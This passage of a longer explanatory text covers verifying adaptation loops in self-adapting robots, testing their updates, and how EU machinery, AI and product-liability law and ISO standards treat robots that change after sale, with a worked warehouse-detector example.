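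The project also aims to produce mathematical evidence about the loop itself. Engineers describe the loop's structure in a specialised text language, and software converts the description into the outline of a precise model. The engineers then complete the model and add safety properties and assumptions about the surroundings. According to a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, this lets them use theorem proving and model checking, which explores the model's possible states. In the TurtleBot's model, the software executes a plan only after the checker has accepted it. But the conversion produces only a skeleton of the checker, and a developer has to write the test inside it. A proof about the loop can therefore show that the software always runs the check, but not that the check is good.

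In both simulation and physical trials, the robot detected blocked views and changed how it moved. In many cases it navigated effectively, though more slowly, with much of its view blocked. Baxter and colleagues give no success rates. The physical trials revealed two faults that simulation had missed. Noise in the laser readings looked like brief obstructions, so the robot sometimes spun for no reason. The scanner's software also departed from the standard format, which made it hard to tell a blocked view from an object out of range. Both faults affected the information that reached the loop, so even a perfect check of the plan would not have caught them. The design therefore allows for another component, a trustworthiness checker, to examine what the loop sends to the robot.

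These results are early. According to the official project description on CORDIS, demonstrations are planned only up to technology readiness level 4, meaning validation in a laboratory. A robot that turns on the spot to see better is also an easy case, because the default plan is harmless and there is time to compute a check. A legged robot with a locked knee has only two or three seconds to compute one.

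When the checker rejects a plan, the software asks the planner for another, so each rejection creates another chance to approve an unsafe plan by mistake. Suppose the checker wrongly approves 1% of unsafe plans and a faulty planner proposes 100 of them. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. A planner that learns from rejections may get one through sooner by finding the kinds of plan that the checker misjudges. Designers can limit the number of attempts, after which the robot uses the default plan, and they can keep the reasons for each rejection out of the planner's training data.

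Conditions may also change during the check. If a trolley's software approves a new braking setting for an empty trolley just as a nurse loads it, the approval is out of date before the setting takes effect. Baxter and colleagues allow the software to analyse a new anomaly while it is still handling an old one, and the planner may then ignore the result of the check on its earlier plan. They also offer a simpler version that does one thing at a time and is easier to verify but slower to react.

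For changes that can wait, Sartaj and colleagues want a single process that tests each update, releases it in stages and rolls it back if necessary, much like the fleet update described earlier. That process would need efficient regression testing, which rechecks the changed parts and confirms that everything else still works. They place this testing last among their testing challenges, to be solved after the correctness of the adaptation loop, uncertainty and the gap between simulation and reality.

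## What do laws and standards require of a robot that changes after it is sold?

A manufacturer that sells robots in the European Union has to satisfy product law even if it tests its updates, releases them in stages and can reverse them. That law has traditionally applied to a machine as it was when it went on sale, but three EU laws now take account of later changes. The Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines, the AI Act covers AI systems, and the Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a product injures someone. Each has its own test for when a change matters.

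### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most robots in factories and warehouses. It excludes motor vehicles, including robotaxis, and machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances, probably including robot vacuum cleaners, that are covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment.

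Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves and then attach the CE marking, which indicates that the machine meets EU rules. For some categories, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products against those rules. One category is systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Stopping a trolley when somebody steps in front of it is a safety function, but choosing the fastest way to stack parcels normally isn't. Much of the learning described in earlier sections therefore needs no outside assessment under this category, even if it changes the robot's behaviour considerably. If a machine contains a self-evolving safety system, the notified body has to assess only that system.

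The regulation's criteria for adding categories to the strict list show why legislators wanted outside assessment. A category must present a serious potential risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Safety functions that learn plausibly meet both requirements.

The manufacturer can choose among three kinds of outside assessment, some of which suit a changing robot much better than others. In a type examination, the notified body examines the design and a specimen, then issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The manufacturer must report every modification that may affect the robot's conformity, and each one needs additional approval. If the robot changed every month and every new version needed approval, one certificate could require about 60 approvals.

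Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's whole system for designing, making and testing its products. The manufacturer must report intended changes to that system. A notified body might therefore approve a procedure for retraining and testing a detector, and leave the manufacturer to apply it each month. The regulation doesn't explain how this works for learned software, so much depends on what notified bodies accept. The remaining option, where the body examines each machine, is impractical for a large fleet.

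### Limits on learning, and what to record

If a robot's behaviour is intended to evolve, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include the hazards from that evolution that are foreseeable when the robot goes on sale. Neither the robot nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation, even while the robot is learning. A self-evolving control system must keep the robot within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the robot at all times.

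These requirements describe something like a fixed safety filter around a changing policy. However, almost any change to a neural network could lead to a hazardous situation, so a literal reading would forbid nearly all learning that affects safety. Under another clause, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the design must come as close as possible. The regulation does not give a probability below which a risk from learning is acceptable.

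Robots must also identify the software they need to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to it. For safety software uploaded after sale, the manufacturer must provide for a version log that is kept for five years after each upload. Self-evolving systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year.

The regulation doesn't specify how detailed the decision records must be. A detector that processes ten images a second for 16 hours a day makes about 210 million decisions a year. Storing only "person" or "no person" for each would take little space, but an investigator would often need the image to check whether the answer was right. Storing images of workers for a year raises privacy problems.

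### When a change is substantial

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, unless they are a private user changing a machine for their own use. A modification is substantial only if it takes place after the machine goes on sale or enters service, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

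A manufacturer's planned monthly update does not meet the second condition for a substantial modification, even if the new version is much worse, because the manufacturer planned it. The manufacturer's other duties still apply, so if it has reason to believe its robots no longer meet the safety requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall them. Substantial modification mainly covers changes made by others. For example, a warehouse operator might retrain a robot's detector on its own images without the manufacturer's involvement. If the result is dangerous enough to require an additional protective device and a change to the safety controls, the operator becomes legally responsible as a manufacturer.

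### What the AI Act adds

The main duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to high-risk AI systems. An AI system that is a safety component of a machine or other product, or is itself the product, is high-risk if a product law listed in the Act requires an outside assessment of that product.

Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A detector that trains on its own pseudo-labels (see the section on perception) creates this kind of feedback loop. The article sets no limit on how far performance may drift, so developers have to choose and justify their own.

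Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Unlike the Machinery Regulation's definition, this one doesn't require that the change make new guards necessary.

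Article 43 also contains an exemption for systems that keep learning. A change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Suppose a rehabilitation robot learns how hard to push a patient's arm. If the provider documented a range of 5 to 20 newtons and the initial assessment covered it, the robot could adapt within that range without a new assessment. If it learned to push with 30 newtons, the exemption would not apply.

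### The 2026 Omnibus

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the AI Act's dates and its treatment of machinery. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The table shows the dates that matter most for robots.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive: national rules due | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation applies | 20 January 2027 |
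| AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |
| New AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The larger change, reflected in the last row, is that the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. Articles 15 and 43 therefore no longer directly bind a warehouse robot's manufacturer. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block within two months.

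These rules must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15 on feedback loops, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They don't have to reflect Article 43, which contains the Act's exemption for planned changes. The new rules could therefore make a manufacturer describe planned changes in its documentation without exempting them. The Commission might still include an equivalent exemption, but the Omnibus doesn't require one.

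Medical robots are different because the AI Act still applies directly to medical devices. The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for them. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers time, but it may also discourage them from improving older systems, since an improved version could be subject to the full set of duties. It is unclear whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change.

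### Industry's objections and the legislators' reasons

Manufacturers objected mainly to overlapping laws and missing standards. A robot maker would have had to show that the same safety function complied with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, often before there was a published standard explaining how. The recitals of the Omnibus, which set out the legislators' reasons, state that late standards and late preparation by national authorities had made the burden heavier than expected. They also acknowledge that the two laws might overlap.

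The legislators moved the AI requirements into machinery law instead of dropping them because they wanted to simplify the rules without lowering protection. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, disagreements about the list of product laws delayed a deal that observers had expected in late April 2026.

The new arrangement should spare manufacturers some duplicate paperwork, but a company that designs a robot in 2027 has to follow the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning without knowing what the delegated acts will add. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist and, to avoid liability, to consider the state of science and technology as well. The advice is sensible, but a small company still couldn't work out from it how many tests a retrained detector needs.

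Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, also objects that the Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term might cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also the much more common systems that learned during training and then stayed fixed. "Evolving" suggests the narrower reading, since a fixed network no longer changes. But that reading leaves out some systems whose risks are just as hard to assess, because a fixed detector can miss a person in a dark coat as easily as one that keeps learning.

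The Omnibus lets Member States gather better evidence by allowing manufacturers to test high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions, using a test plan agreed with the authorities.

### Who pays for what a robot learns

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), governs compensation after an injury, whereas safety law aims to prevent one. It applies to products that go on sale or enter service after 8 December 2026. Member States must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Software counts as a product, whether it comes with a robot or separately.

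An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive largely removes this defence for makers of learning robots. The defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates. A company that can update its robots over the internet therefore can't use this defence for a dangerous software version, and it may be liable for failing to fix one.

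If the car in the 2020 US roadmap that ran its engine in a closed garage injured someone in the EU, the manufacturer could be excused for not foreseeing the danger only if it proved that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This would be hard because the danger of exhaust in a closed garage is well known.

In the roadmap's other example, a home robot runs software from another company, and liability depends on whether the robot's maker authorised or consented to the software. If it did, both companies can be liable for a defect in the software. If the owner installed the software without the maker's agreement, the software company can still be liable for its own product.

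Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This matters for neural networks, because an injured worker can hardly be expected to explain why a particular version of the network failed to detect them.

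It is less clear which records the worker can use. The Machinery Regulation requires software logs and decision records, but "exclusively" for demonstrating conformity when a national authority asks for them. A court might still order a company to disclose them under the liability directive, but neither law addresses this conflict.

### What the standards cover

Standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary. They gain legal weight in the EU when a European standards body adopts them for a particular law and the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to them. A product that follows such a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can use another method, but then it has to show that the product meets those requirements.

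ISO/TS 15066, the source of the distance rule in the section on safety filters, is not binding by itself. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the material from ISO/TS 15066 on robots that work near people.

ISO 10218:2025 has one part for robots and another for complete applications, such as a robot cell with its tools, fences and sensors. It covers stopping, speed limits, contact with people and the reliability of safety functions. It excludes most robots for homes, healthcare and public places. It doesn't set out how to train or validate a learned safety function, or when to retest it after retraining. A manufacturer can apply the standard's general requirements to a robot with a learned policy, but they don't specify how to show that a learned detector is reliable enough.

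A common reliability rating for machine safety, performance level d, allows on average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a learned detector misses one person in 10,000 and meets ten people an hour. It will miss somebody about once every 1,000 hours, a thousand times as often as the rating allows. The two figures measure different things, because the rating was designed around faults in components and software, and this detector misses people even when it runs exactly as designed.

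Three other documents are more directly relevant, but in 2025 all of them were still drafts, which give no presumption of conformity:

- ISO 25785-1 is for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids. These robots make a basic safety measure difficult, since cutting the power can make them fall on someone. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". It also allows an operational stop, in which the motors keep their power, if the robot monitors and maintains the stopped state.
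- The revision of ISO 13482 would extend a 2014 standard for personal care robots to service robots more generally. The 2014 edition covers mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movement and machines that carry people.
- ISO/IEC TS 22440 deals with AI in safety functions. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which distinguishes AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards from AI that needs additional methods and AI for which no adequate methods are known.

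The last document could help most with learned detectors, but with a specification for AI in general, robot makers would still have to decide what counts as a representative set of people, floors and lighting.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for products that keep changing. In December 2022, Congress explicitly allowed it to approve future changes to medical devices, and the agency issued final guidance for devices with AI two years later. The manufacturer submits the device with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

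The testing protocol has to cover collecting new data, retraining, testing performance and releasing the update. It also sets the acceptance criteria before anyone has seen the results. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. If a new version fails the tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changes outside the plan go through the normal process, which may require a new submission. The device must also keep its intended use, however many authorised updates it receives.

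The FDA's approach resembles the AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance, but the FDA gives manufacturers much more guidance on what to submit. Article 43 of the AI Act requires a provider to determine and document the changes but specifies little about how to do so. The Machinery Regulation has no explicit equivalent, although full quality assurance might serve a similar purpose.

An average detection rate can hide dangerous misses, so a regulator would need to require that the tests in such a plan have separate criteria for the people and situations most at risk. The FDA procedure covers only medical devices. A warehouse robot in the US needs no comparable approval, and the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots.

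### A warehouse robot with a detector retrained every month

Suppose a company starts selling a new warehouse robot in the EU in March 2027. The robot uses cameras and a neural network to detect people, and it stops when somebody is too close. Every month, the company retrains the network on images from its customers' warehouses, tests it on its own computers and sends it to the whole fleet. The network does not change between updates.

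Under the Machinery Regulation, the outcome depends on whether the detector performs a safety function and whether monthly retraining makes it self-evolving.

| Arrangement | Outside assessment of the detector | Effect of each monthly update |
|---|---|---|
| A separate safety-rated laser scanner stops the robot, and the learned detector only helps it plan smoother routes | Probably none | The company checks that the new version can't interfere with the scanner |
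| The learned detector stops the robot, and "self-evolving" covers only learning on the robot itself | Apparently none if the company builds the detector into its own robot | The company tests and documents the new version itself |
| The learned detector stops the robot, and "self-evolving" includes monthly retraining | Required | Additional approval if the change may affect conformity, or release under an approved quality system |

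The second row is surprising because whether anyone outside the company examines a robot's built-in person detector seems to depend on whether the detector counts as "self-evolving", a term the regulation doesn't define. The regulation puts devices that detect people on a separate, less strict list, and a manufacturer can assess a device on that list itself only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. But that entry seems to exclude a detector that the company builds into its own robot and doesn't sell separately, whereas the entry for self-evolving systems expressly includes built-in ones.

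The company could avoid much of the uncertainty by choosing the first arrangement, because monthly retraining doesn't affect the laser scanner. However, the robot would also stop for boxes and hanging plastic.

If the detector is the safety function, the five-year log must include every version, and the robot must be able to show which one it is running. The company's updates are not substantial modifications, because it planned them. If the detector also counts as self-evolving, the robot must keep records of its decisions for a year, and its control system must always allow correction. From August 2028, the delegated acts should add duties on feedback loops and incident reporting if the detector counts as high-risk. That classification depends on whether the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment, which depends on the undefined term "self-evolving".

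The rules also don't define what makes a new version worse. Suppose the old network missed 40 of 10,000 people in a test, including 5 of the 100 in dark coats. The new one misses 30 people, 20 of them in dark coats. The average risk has fallen by a quarter, but the risk to people in dark coats has quadrupled. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to minimise all relevant risks, which suggests that the manufacturer should reject the new version or fix it before release. But the regulation doesn't specify how to divide people into groups, so a manufacturer that didn't count people in dark coats separately would see only an improvement.

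Suppose the robot hits a worker in a dark coat in November 2027. Under the Product Liability Directive, the company can't escape liability by arguing that the March version was safe, because the company supplied the update. The worker could ask the court to order the company to disclose the test results for both versions. If the detector is a product in its own right, its failure is especially relevant, because a court must consider any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". The directive covers the worker's injury but not damage to the employer's shelves, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes.

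A customer that bought an earlier model in November 2026 may receive the same update on the same day. That robot went on sale before the new directive applied, so the 1985 liability rules cover the machine. The updated software might count as a new product under the new directive, and a substantial modification could also bring the robot under it. Until courts decide such cases, two workers injured by robots running the same version of the network may have different rights, depending on when the robots went on sale.
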